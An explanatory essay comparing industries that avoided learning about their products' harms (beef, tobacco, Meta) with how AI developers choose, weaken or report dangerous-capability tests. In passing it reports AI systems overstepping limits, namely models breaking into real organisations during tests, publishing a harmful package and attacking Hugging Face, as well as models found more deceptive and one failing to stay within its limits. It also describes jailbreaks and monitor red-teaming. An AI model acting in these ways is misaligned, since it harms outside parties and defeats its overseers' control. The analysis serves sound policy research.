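American beef suppliers discouraged their customers from testing the meat. Companies called grinders buy fatty trimmings from several slaughterhouses and mix them into ground beef. The trimmings can carry E. coli O157:H7, a bacterial strain that can cause kidney failure. Since 1994 the US Department of Agriculture has treated ground beef containing it as unfit for sale.

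Michael Moss of the New York Times reported in *E. Coli Path Shows Flaws in Beef Inspection* (2009) that many big slaughterhouses would sell only to grinders who agreed not to test their shipments for E. coli. His sources were officials at two large grinding companies. The food safety officer of one, American Foodservice, said that it had stopped testing trimmings about ten years earlier because slaughterhouses wouldn't sell to it otherwise. A grinder that found E. coli would have to tell the government, which would trace the meat to the slaughterhouse. Costco tested trimmings before grinding them, and said that the meat company Tyson refused to supply it for that reason.

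The slaughterhouses feared that if one grinder found contamination, they would have to recall meat they had sold to others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slaughterhouse divides each day's trimmings among ten grinders. On one day in a hundred, the meat is contaminated and the slaughterhouse's own tests miss it. If one grinder tests and finds the bacteria, the slaughterhouse must recall all ten shipments, at a cost of $500,000. Selling to that grinder therefore costs it an average of $5,000 a day in recalls. If it earns only $2,000 a day from the grinder's orders, it does better to turn the grinder away. The calculation leaves out lawsuits from people who fall ill, but these are less of a threat when a hamburger contains meat from several slaughterhouses and nobody can tell which one was at fault.

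Tyson told Moss that it did not and could not forbid grinders to test, and that it tested its own trimmings and saw no need for grinders to test them again. If that is right, the slaughterhouses were not simply avoiding information. A slaughterhouse that finds E. coli before selling its trimmings can have them cooked, which kills the bacteria. A grinder's test comes later, when the rest of the meat may already be with other customers, and the slaughterhouse cannot keep the result from the government.

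The evidence for the practice comes from grinders and Costco, who spoke to a reporter and had their own reasons to blame suppliers. It still points to a gap in the economic models, in which a firm decides only whether to run its own tests. Buyers of old houses tested more for lead once sellers had to disclose it, but a powerful supplier may be able to stop its buyers from testing its products.

### The tobacco companies' agreement

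Cigarette makers went further and agreed with each other on what not to study. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the main American cigarette companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking, and that they had a "gentlemen's agreement" not to do certain biological research on smoking and health in their own laboratories. In this kind of research, scientists expose animals to smoke, or paint their skin with tar, and look for disease.

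The evidence included a 1968 memo in which Helmut Wakeham, Philip Morris's head of research, complained that some other companies seemed to be doing more biological studies in their own facilities despite the agreement. He wanted Philip Morris to do such work too. One rival, R.J. Reynolds, studied the effects of smoke on animals in a laboratory that its staff called the Mouse House. The company closed the laboratory in 1970 and dismissed its scientists.

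Philip Morris soon bought a laboratory in Cologne, Germany. Wakeham had recommended it as a place to do work the company was reluctant to do in the United States. A senior Philip Morris scientist later wrote a note asking for important letters from Cologne to be sent to his home, where he would act on them and then destroy them. By then the company was getting the knowledge and hiding the evidence, rather than avoiding the knowledge.

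No law required tobacco companies to publish research on their own products. But smokers who sued could demand internal documents, and the companies had told the public since 1954 that nobody had proved smoking caused disease. Judge Kessler found that the industry's lawyers "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake".

Philip Morris stopped research on nicotine that was already producing results. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a scientist at the company, found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine. He told Congress in 1994 that the company made him withdraw a paper that a journal had accepted, and closed his laboratory in 1984. Earlier in the month that DeNoble testified, the head of Philip Morris's American business had told Congress that he believed nicotine was not addictive.

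At trial the companies denied that any agreement had existed. They could also point to outside research they had paid for and animal studies some of them had run. Wakeham's complaint shows that companies broke the agreement, but it is also good evidence that there was one. An appeals court upheld most of Kessler's ruling in 2009.

As with the apple sellers, a good result from one company would have made smokers suspicious of brands that reported nothing. The agreement made such a result less likely. A bad result for one brand would also have hurt its rivals, since cigarettes are so similar, so each company had an interest in its rivals not studying their products.

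Tobacco companies avoided producing proof in their own laboratories that smoking causes lung cancer, which would have been harder to dismiss in public and in court than outside research. This did not keep the danger secret, since the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964, from research done outside the industry, that smoking causes lung cancer.

### Meta's research on its users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the most similar of these firms to an AI developer. It employs researchers to study how its software affects users, and it can change the software at any time. No general law requires Meta to publish their findings. But consumer protection laws forbid companies to mislead the public, so an internal study that contradicts Meta's public statements can become evidence of deception. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research, including findings on Instagram's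 effects on teenage girls.

In Project Mercury, a disputed study from 2020, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure what happens when people stop using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in a lawsuit by American school districts (Insurance Journal, *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, 2025). The filing alleges that Meta then called off further work instead of publishing the findings (The National, 2025).

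According to the filing, Meta internally dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. A staff researcher disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", and another employee compared keeping quiet about the findings to the tobacco industry's behaviour, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media’s Mental Health Impact*. Meta denies suppressing the findings and says it ended the project because of concerns about the study itself, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta defends itself against discontinued report showing harm* (2025).

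Meta's worry about the media could have been sound. People in such a study know that they have given up Facebook, and if they have read that it is bad for them, they may expect to feel better and say that they do. The natural response would be a better study, such as one that compared people's expectations with what they later reported. Calling off the work left the question open, and a weak study is no use to outsiders if it is unpublished. On the school districts' account, Meta hid its result and chose not to obtain a more reliable one. The public documents don't show whether Meta would have continued if the first result had been favorable.

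### What Meta's lawyers told its researchers

The evidence about lawyers comes from four internal documents written between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta already faced a large group of lawsuits over young users. Meta handed over the documents by mistake in a case brought by the District of Columbia, then asked for them back, saying they contained confidential legal advice. Courts normally protect such advice, but not if the client sought it to commit a crime, fraud or similar misconduct.

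Judge Yvonne Williams read the documents and refused Meta's request in October 2025. In two of them, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of their work showing that Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable because of their stage of development, since government investigators might use those parts. The third was about the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because it could put Meta at risk in lawsuits. The last was about a presentation to executives on harmful content that teenagers had seen. According to the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, the lawyers explicitly advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research.

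Williams found probable cause, which means reasonable grounds for suspicion and is much less than proof. She wrote that she was not being asked to decide whether Meta had acted on the advice to commit misconduct. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. That reply doesn't address the third document, because if lawyers block a study before it starts, there are no findings to delete.

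Other courts then looked at the same four documents and disagreed with her.

| Court | Date | Ruling on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| D.C. Superior Court | October 2025 | Meta must hand over the documents, because the advice may have furthered misconduct |
| Federal court in northern California | 12 January 2026 | No misconduct shown, because Meta had kept the versions from before and after the advice |
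| Los Angeles County Superior Court | 15 January 2026 | No misconduct shown, because nothing suggested that Meta had destroyed or concealed evidence |
| D.C. Court of Appeals | 16 July 2026 | Refused to overturn Williams's order, finding no clear and indisputable error |

The California rulings appear in the *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the business federation filed in support of Meta's appeal in Washington. The federal court had sworn statements that Williams had declined to consider, in which employees denied destroying anything. Meta was asking for an emergency order that courts grant only for the plainest errors, so the appeal's failure doesn't mean that the appeals judges agreed with Williams.

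The Los Angeles ruling matters most for strategic ignorance. The judge held that lawyers' advice about "the direction of a client's future research activities" stays confidential as long as the client doesn't destroy research evidence or hide it in the lawsuit. Opponents can tell a jury that a company dropped a line of research, but they can't see the legal advice behind the decision. So although shredding a study is illegal, a company that follows its lawyers' advice not to begin one can keep its reasons private.

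The Chamber argued that company lawyers routinely give such advice, telling staff not to write careless speculation that an opponent could present as the company's view. The brief cites a guide for corporate lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. This advice can make a report more accurate if it leads a researcher to delete an unsupported legal conclusion, but it leaves her managers knowing less if she drops a well-supported finding or doesn't look for it.

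In August 2026 another judge in the federal case, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, took a different view. She said that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice and "not protected", according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She was considering testimony from Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who says that company lawyers pushed him to change his findings. She also doubted that his testimony was relevant, since he had studied virtual reality and the case concerned Facebook and Instagram. If other judges agree that such comments are not protected, companies will find it harder to conceal why they redirected a study.

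### Not finding out who is a child

Virtual reality, Sattizahn's field, provides the example closest to the economists' homeowner. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. For a service aimed at the general public, this duty applies only if the company actually knows that the user is under 13, so a company that doesn't find out its users' ages can keep all of them without seeking consent.

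Cayce Savage, another former Meta researcher, testified alongside Sattizahn before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. She said Meta deliberately ignored the many young children using its headsets, and that acknowledging them would have forced the company to remove them and report fewer active users to shareholders. Meta rejected the allegations as nonsense based on selectively leaked documents. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues related to its virtual reality division, including the safety of young people.

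A firm could approve 180 studies and still refuse the one that would show how many of its users are under 13. A researcher may also know that lawyers rejected a proposal without knowing whether a different team already had the answer. So neither the number of approved studies nor the testimony settles whether Meta avoided studying its own products. And if it was as obvious as Savage said that children were using the headsets, a court might decide that Meta actually knew. The states that took Meta to trial in August 2026 accused it of breaking the same Act on its social media platforms, according to NPR's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026). Meta denied the allegations.

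### What the research cost Meta in court

Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. One, in New Mexico, found that the company had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and about the platforms' effects on children's mental health, and imposed a $375 million penalty (WXXI News, *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety*, 2026). In August the judge in that case ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people (Ortutay and Yu, 2026).

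A day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the case of a woman who had used social media compulsively since childhood. The jury concluded that the companies' executives knew they had built addictive products. Half of the $6 million award was punitive damages, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta said that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and it had appealed by July.

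These verdicts partly support the fear that a company's own research will be used against it. The New Mexico penalty was for hiding knowledge, much like the fine in Dahm and colleagues' model. NPR reported that the prosecution in the states' trial relied heavily on internal messages and studies, which Meta's lawyer said were taken out of context. Prosecutors would have had less to quote from a company with no research staff.

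Avoiding research would not have made Meta safe, though. New Mexico also relied on an undercover investigation in which state agents opened accounts posing as children and recorded the sexual approaches they received and how Meta responded. The agents needed no access to Meta's internal research to gather that evidence, so they could have done so whatever Meta had chosen to study.

On 26 August 2026, eight days after the states' trial began, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by dozens of states. Bracy reports in *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement* that an independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years. The settlement will also create an independent foundation for research on social media, and Meta will give it data from users who consent. That should allow some studies that Meta's managers and lawyers can't cancel. The foundation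 will still depend on Meta for data, and people who agree to share theirs may differ from those who don't.

### How common the practice is

These cases became public because somebody was injured, a lawyer or reporter took an interest, and the documents or witnesses still existed. They can't show what share of firms avoid studying their products, because nobody has counted the firms that faced the same choice and ran the study.

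A firm that succeeds in avoiding research leaves few records of doing so. If nobody proposes a study, there is no memo rejecting it, and if a lawyer advises against one by phone, there may be no record. Most of the documents about Meta exist because it hired researchers who wanted to do such studies and objected when they couldn't. If two companies are equally harmful, the one with a large research department will probably look worse in court than the one that never hired researchers. Counting lawsuits could therefore make avoidance look rarer than it is.

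The count could also be too high. Opposing lawyers choose the most damaging lines from millions of pages, and they may claim that a firm dropped a study out of fear of the results when it had other, good reasons. In the four Meta documents, researchers were repeating what lawyers had told them, so even the judges who read the documents saw the lawyers' reasons second-hand. Settlements also end cases before anyone hears the firm's side in full. Because Meta settled with the states, no court will decide in that case whether its lawyers changed what its researchers were able to find.

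## Can AI developers limit what they learn about their models, and have they?

An AI developer can limit what it learns about a model by skipping tests or by running weak ones. It can run every test on its list and still learn little, depending on which version of the model it tests, how hard it tries to draw out a bad result and when it stops. A duty to disclose covers only what the developer finds, so a weak test lets it truthfully publish a reassuring result.

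### Which dangers to look for

AI developers decide for themselves which risks to test for, and the largest companies have chosen similar ones. They test whether a model can help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research, and whether it deceives the people it works for. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, grades nine developers with the help of seven independent experts. One expert called the usual definition of dangerous capabilities "overly narrow" and saw no discussion of how developers choose the risks.

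The lists may reflect who does the testing. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues, without offering measurements, that in-house red teams are mostly adult technical professionals, who test for the failures they can imagine, and that teams rushing to launch have little reason to bring in specialists on children or old people. If so, a company can miss a danger to teenagers without anyone deciding not to look for it.

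A developer can't easily stay ignorant of an ability that it sells. In a technical report on what its GLM-5 model can do, the Chinese company Z.ai published the model's score on CyberGym, which tests whether AI can find weaknesses in real software. Anthropic uses the same test to assess how dangerous its models are. Programmers will pay for a model that finds bugs, so developers will measure this ability whatever the law requires. They won't learn much about a model's ability to manipulate people unless they set out to measure it, because few customers pay for that.

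### Testing a model that refuses

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters to block whatever gets through. Testers who use this finished version learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. Attackers look for jailbreaks, wordings that trick the model, or pay to train it further on their own data, and they may one day steal it. Anyone who can download a model can train the refusals out of it. To learn what a model can do, testers therefore need a version that doesn't refuse, which developers call a helpful-only model.

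Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that developers should test models with and without safeguards and report both results. They tried this on four models that are now old. Because they had no helpful-only versions, they measured dangerous knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. The table gives the results from *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of the work.

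| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

Testing only refusals would have made o1 look about as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 had far more knowledge that an attacker could use if its safeguards failed. If only knowledge had been tested, o1 would have looked no safer than GPT-4o, which complied with half of the dangerous requests.

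Companies have a practical excuse for skipping the helpful-only test. They may train a model to be useful and to refuse in the same process, so they would have to build a version without safeguards separately.

### How many attempts to make

Elicitation covers the tools and instructions that testers give a model and how many attempts they allow it. The number of attempts is the easiest of these to quantify.

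Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task, such as breaking into a practice network, in 2 percent of attempts, and that one attempt has no effect on the next. The chance that a test of n attempts finds at least one success is

chance of finding the danger = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

With 10 attempts this is 18 percent, and with 100 attempts it is 87 percent. The table's last column gives the highest success rate that a developer can't rule out if every attempt fails, at the 95 percent confidence level that scientists commonly use.

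| Attempts | Chance of finding a danger that appears 2% of the time | Highest success rate not ruled out if all attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 16 | 28% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 3% |

If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts, a developer that stops after 10 will probably be able to publish, truthfully, that the model never succeeded. A criminal who makes 1,000 attempts should expect about 20 successes. A model that failed 10 times might still succeed a quarter of the time, but only readers who know the number of attempts can discount the developer's claim, much as Grossman's apple buyers discount an unlabelled box.

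Extra attempts cost little compared with the delay they might cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt costs $100 and that a single success would force the developer to delay a release at a cost of $10 million. Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds $9,000 to the cost of the test and about $6.8 million to the expected cost of delay. The cost of the attempts is therefore a poor explanation for stopping at 10. The developer may still want to know whether the model is dangerous, because a danger found after release could cost it more than $10 million.

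Weak elicitation has the same effect as stopping early. If the testers leave out a useful tool and the model's success rate falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, 100 attempts will include a success only 18 percent of the time, the same as 10 attempts with the tool. This will be harder for outsiders to spot, since a company can report the number of attempts but has no simple figure for how good its instructions were.

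The leading developers do publish how many attempts they give their models in some tests. According to evidence compiled by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 16 attempts at each of its hacking puzzles and scored it on whether it would solve a puzzle within 12. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 10 attempts at each puzzle in one set, and five at each of 50 browser faults in another test. The scoring rule also affects the result. If a model solves a puzzle once in 16 attempts, a random 12 of those attempts will include the success 75 percent of the time, but a single random attempt will be the success only 6 percent of the time.

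More attempts at the hacking puzzles would have revealed little, because both models solved nearly all of them. Anthropic acknowledged that its newest models were too capable for this kind of test and said it was looking for new ones. A developer that kept using such a test would publish high scores without learning how much more its models could do.

### When to test, and which version

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that, according to one person who tested GPT-4, testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. A company that allows only a week for testing will miss capabilities that take two months to find, however many attempts it makes.

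A developer also decides which releases need new tests. It can treat an updated model as a minor revision and rely on the previous model's results, which is sensible if little has changed. But the developer itself judges how much has changed, and it may need to test the model to be sure.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that a powerful AI model could also be dangerous while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model itself could sabotage the company's research. METR argues that testing before release suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, like cars and toys, and recommends that AI developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

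Companies use unreleased models heavily. Anthropic said that its staff widely used Mythos, its most capable model in early 2026, in the later stages of the model's development, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work on its models only after a period of broad internal use. It was the only one of the nine developers to disclose how its external tests related to internal use, so the others' tests may finish at least as late.

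### What staff write down

A developer can reach a conclusion about its model without producing a test result that anyone could later quote. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.7 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic based this decision partly on the trend in its models' abilities and partly on the judgement of the official responsible for its safety framework, who had talked to staff and watched how they worked. Anthropic also ran tests on research tasks but didn't use them in the decision.

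The judgement may well have been better than any single test, and Anthropic described it openly, but outsiders can't repeat it. The institute's reviewers complained that developers rarely set numerical thresholds, so it is unclear what evidence would require a company to add safeguards. This weakens one motive for avoiding tests, since a bad score doesn't automatically trigger a costly response.

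Outside reviewers can also learn from internal documents only what staff wrote down, and they can ask only about things they suspect. For METR's review of whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic provided existing internal documents and answered written and spoken questions.

### What outside researchers may test

Once a company has released a model, independent researchers can look for dangers it missed, unless the company stops them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, written mostly by academic researchers, reports that in 2024 the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of what such researchers do, including jailbreaking. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist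 who was showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures.

The researchers drew mostly on their own and colleagues' experience, and they admitted that this left out people whom the rules had deterred from starting. They noted that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. But fear of losing an account affected what people chose to study. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run without an account, and some may have chosen milder attacks over more offensive ones.

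A developer that bars outside testers avoids findings it couldn't control, much like the slaughterhouses that refused to sell to companies that tested their meat. But the developer also has a reason the slaughterhouses lacked, because a researcher trying to get bomb-making instructions out of a chatbot looks like a criminal trying to do the same.

The researchers proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed accepted rules for reporting faults. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their policies. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would agree not to suspend these testers' accounts. It could let universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers in advance, or set up a fair and open appeals process for anyone it had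 suspended.

They argued that this wouldn't help criminals, because the protection would depend on how a person had behaved, and someone who misused the model wouldn't qualify. It also wouldn't protect researchers from criminal law, so it wouldn't solve the problem of testing image models for child abuse material.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though its scope remained somewhat unclear. Several developers have since invited more outside testing. According to the Future of Life Institute, by 2026 OpenAI was paying people who found jailbreaks that got past its biological safeguards, and Meta offered rewards for finding faults related to catastrophic risks. Anthropic let a METR employee spend three weeks attacking the systems that monitor its internal AI agents, and he found several new vulnerabilities. In September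 2026 Anthropic promised to host outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

These arrangements give outsiders far better access than an ordinary account would, but the company decides whom to invite and what they can see. Reviewers for the institute also worried that testers may be less independent when developers pay them, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. A safe harbour would protect researchers whom no company has invited.

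### What each developer has published

The Future of Life Institute examined each developer's main model using evidence available up to 3 June 2026. The table shows which kinds of test it found in public documents and how its experts graded each company's risk assessment. The grades also took outside testing into account.

| Developer and model | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Automating AI research | Deception or scheming | Manipulating people | Grade |
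|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | D− |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | Score only | No | No | No | F |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | No | No | No | No | No | F |
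| DeepSeek, V4 | No | No | No | No | No | F |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No | No | No | No | No | F |

A "no" means the institute found no published test. The institute warns that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are true.

OpenAI published results for its o1 model with and without safeguards, which Bowen and colleagues considered the most thorough reporting by any developer at the time. But it launched Deep Research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports, in February 2025, about three weeks before publishing the system card. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, telling TechCrunch that the model wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get one. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, down from several months.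 OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

**Google DeepMind** published tests of Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on, although customers could train the model further on any data they chose, which made the safeguards easy to remove. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published no model card (its name for a system card) until April. It described the release as experimental and said it had already done safety tests. That September, Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that civil society groups were worried the company was breaking its voluntary commitments through a new way of releasing models. By 2026 Google's published testing was much broader, though the account of Gemini 3.1 Pro relied partly on a report about the earlier Gemini 3 Pro.

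In 2024, Anthropic tested how much "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 could help with weapons. It didn't say how often these versions still refused, or report how well the finished models' safeguards worked. For Claude Opus 4.7, it described tests on several versions of the model, including helpful-only ones, and compared the results with those of its stronger Mythos model.

Meta released Llama 3.1 for anyone to download and said only that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious users could do. Bowen and colleagues couldn't tell whether Meta had tested the model with its safeguards on or off. Meta had also published cybersecurity tests of models supposedly "without guardrails" that still refused requests. By contrast, Meta tested a helpful-only version of Muse Spark and reported that, without safeguards, the model reached Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical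 and biological weapons.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one in August. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI had results that it hadn't yet published. For Grok 4.1, experts found weak attempts to draw out the model's full capabilities and no tests of whether it could automate AI research.

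**Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai** published almost nothing on dangerous capabilities. All four release models that people can download. Testing without safeguards matters most for these models, because any user can remove the safeguards and the company can't withdraw the model later. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index's framework didn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. But that way of developing models seems a reason for more testing before release.

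The institute also found that none of the nine developers had run a human uplift trial on the models it examined. Google's evidence came closest, as its report on Gemini 3 Pro included early results from an outside laboratory's trial. Almost none of the developers had an independent body check the safety tests they ran themselves.

### Whether speed and cost explain the gaps

Companies in a hurry would leave most of the same gaps in their testing. *The Watchtower Imperative* argues that competition leads companies to run tests that only confirm a model is ready to launch, instead of looking for as many failures as possible. A company trying to release a model before its rivals will shorten its tests whether or not it has to publish the results. If the tests delay the release, staff will also be under pressure to rush them, even if that means doing them badly.

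Cost best explains the missing uplift trials. They need volunteers and often a laboratory, and no developer, even among those that test most, has run one on its main model. If companies were avoiding bad news, the gaps would probably depend more on how much each company had to lose.

xAI's missing tests of AI research are harder to explain by cost. Ready-made tests exist, though they need a lot of computing power and are difficult to run reliably. A company that can pay to train a leading model can probably afford them. But the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, so perhaps nobody there thought the tests important. Someone has to think about a test before avoiding it strategically, and a company with little interest in safety may never get that far.

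The timing is also evidence against disclosure laws being the main cause of the gaps that Bowen and colleagues found. Those gaps concern models from 2024 and early 2025, before California's law requiring large developers to publish safety information took effect in January 2026. Developers had other reasons to avoid bad results then, including their own safety frameworks and fear of bad publicity, but they had no general legal duty to publish. Since then, Meta and Google have published more tests, whereas the theoretical models predict that a disclosure duty would have the opposite effect. However, the developers' AI models have also become more dangerous, which makes the need for testing more obvious, and the EU has begun to regulate them.

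Developers have also reduced what they stand to lose from a bad test result. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to stop work unilaterally if a model became too dangerous, in some cases making the decision depend on what competitors do. A promise to pause increases the firm's loss from a bad result, which makes testing less worthwhile for the firm. Dropping the promise leaves the public less protected once a danger is known, but gives the developer less reason to avoid finding out.

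According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds in June 2026, within days of its public release. Fable 5 is a version of Anthropic's most powerful technology with safeguards. NDTV describes the order as a ban on releasing Mythos to foreigners and reports that the government lifted it on 30 June. Anthropic had published evidence that Mythos could find thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. Nobody has shown that this publication caused the order, but a rival could conclude that carefully measuring and announcing such abilities is risky.

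### When developers publish bad results

Leading AI developers have repeatedly found and announced serious dangers in their models, which they would rarely do if they were mainly trying not to know. Besides Meta's finding on Muse Spark, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 was "slightly more misaligned" than earlier models, meaning somewhat more likely to act against people's intentions. xAI found in its own tests that Grok 4.1 was more deceptive than its predecessor.

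In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks in its safety framework, and it limited access to the model's full abilities. The announcement came after the order against Anthropic, so OpenAI knew that the government might react. But the announcement could also help sales, unlike news of a defect in an ordinary product, such as faulty bicycle brakes. OpenAI claims that Astra leads the field in cybersecurity, and a company buying software to defend itself may be attracted by a model that is too dangerous for general release.

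A finding that a model doesn't do as it is told has no such appeal. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given. This is the best evidence that a developer will look for unwelcome results, but it comes from one company, which was already under scrutiny because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July.

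A developer may also stop testing because the tests are dangerous. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during badly configured cybersecurity tests. A harmful software package that Mythos 5 published had run on 15 systems. Anthropic then halted its external cyber tests, so for a time it learned less about what its models could do. The number of tests alone would not have shown whether it was avoiding bad results, but it had announced the bad results and explained why it was stopping.

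A company that publishes some bad results may still not test for everything it should. The examples come from companies that already test a lot, and they concern standard dangers that outsiders expect developers to test for. They are weak evidence of how developers handle dangers that no safety framework lists, where the incentive to stay ignorant is stronger.

No public document or testimony appears to show an AI developer skipping or weakening a test because it would have to disclose the result. The comparable evidence about tobacco companies and Meta came out through lawsuits and former employees, in some cases decades after the events. By June 2026, only two of the nine developers in the index, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. Few lawsuits against AI developers have reached the stage where internal records become public. In the best-known of them, Adam Raine's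 family accuse OpenAI of rushing its tests, not of avoiding a result it would have had to publish.

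## Which AI laws require testing, and which only require disclosure?

Among the main rules in Europe and the United States, only the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for serious dangers. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a plan for assessing dangers, follow it and report what they find. The six companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 promised to monitor their models for danger, but the accord isn't law.

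A hypothetical developer earns $2 billion a year and has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its programmers notice that the model finds security flaws in code that earlier versions missed. They suspect it could help a criminal break into a company's network, but nobody has run a dangerous-capability evaluation for cyberattacks. The developer plans to release the model next month in Europe and the United States.

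| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Framework and audits from January 2028 | September 2026 |
| Must the developer test? | Yes | Only as its own framework promises | Only as its own framework promises | Only as its own framework promises | It promises to monitor its models |
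| To what standard? | The state of the art | Its own | Its own | Its own | None set |
| What records must it keep? | Its tests and their results | Uncensored copies of what it publishes, for five years | Same as California | Same, plus the audit reports | None set |
| What must it publish? | Under the Code, a summary if needed to deal with a risk | Its framework, and summaries of its assessments at release | Same as California | Same, plus an edited audit report | Nothing |
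| What must it tell the government? | Test documents on request; under the Code, a report by release | Summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents within 15 days | The same summaries; incidents within 72 hours | The same summaries; incidents within 72 hours | Nothing |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
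| Does ignorance excuse it? | No, if it carelessly failed to test | Mostly, if it followed its framework | Mostly, if it followed its framework | Mostly, if it followed its framework | There is no penalty to escape |

### The EU's duty to test

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to have a significant effect across the Union, for example on public health or security. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

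Developers must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must carry out and document adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. These duties apply regardless of what the developer already knows about its model or has promised to test.

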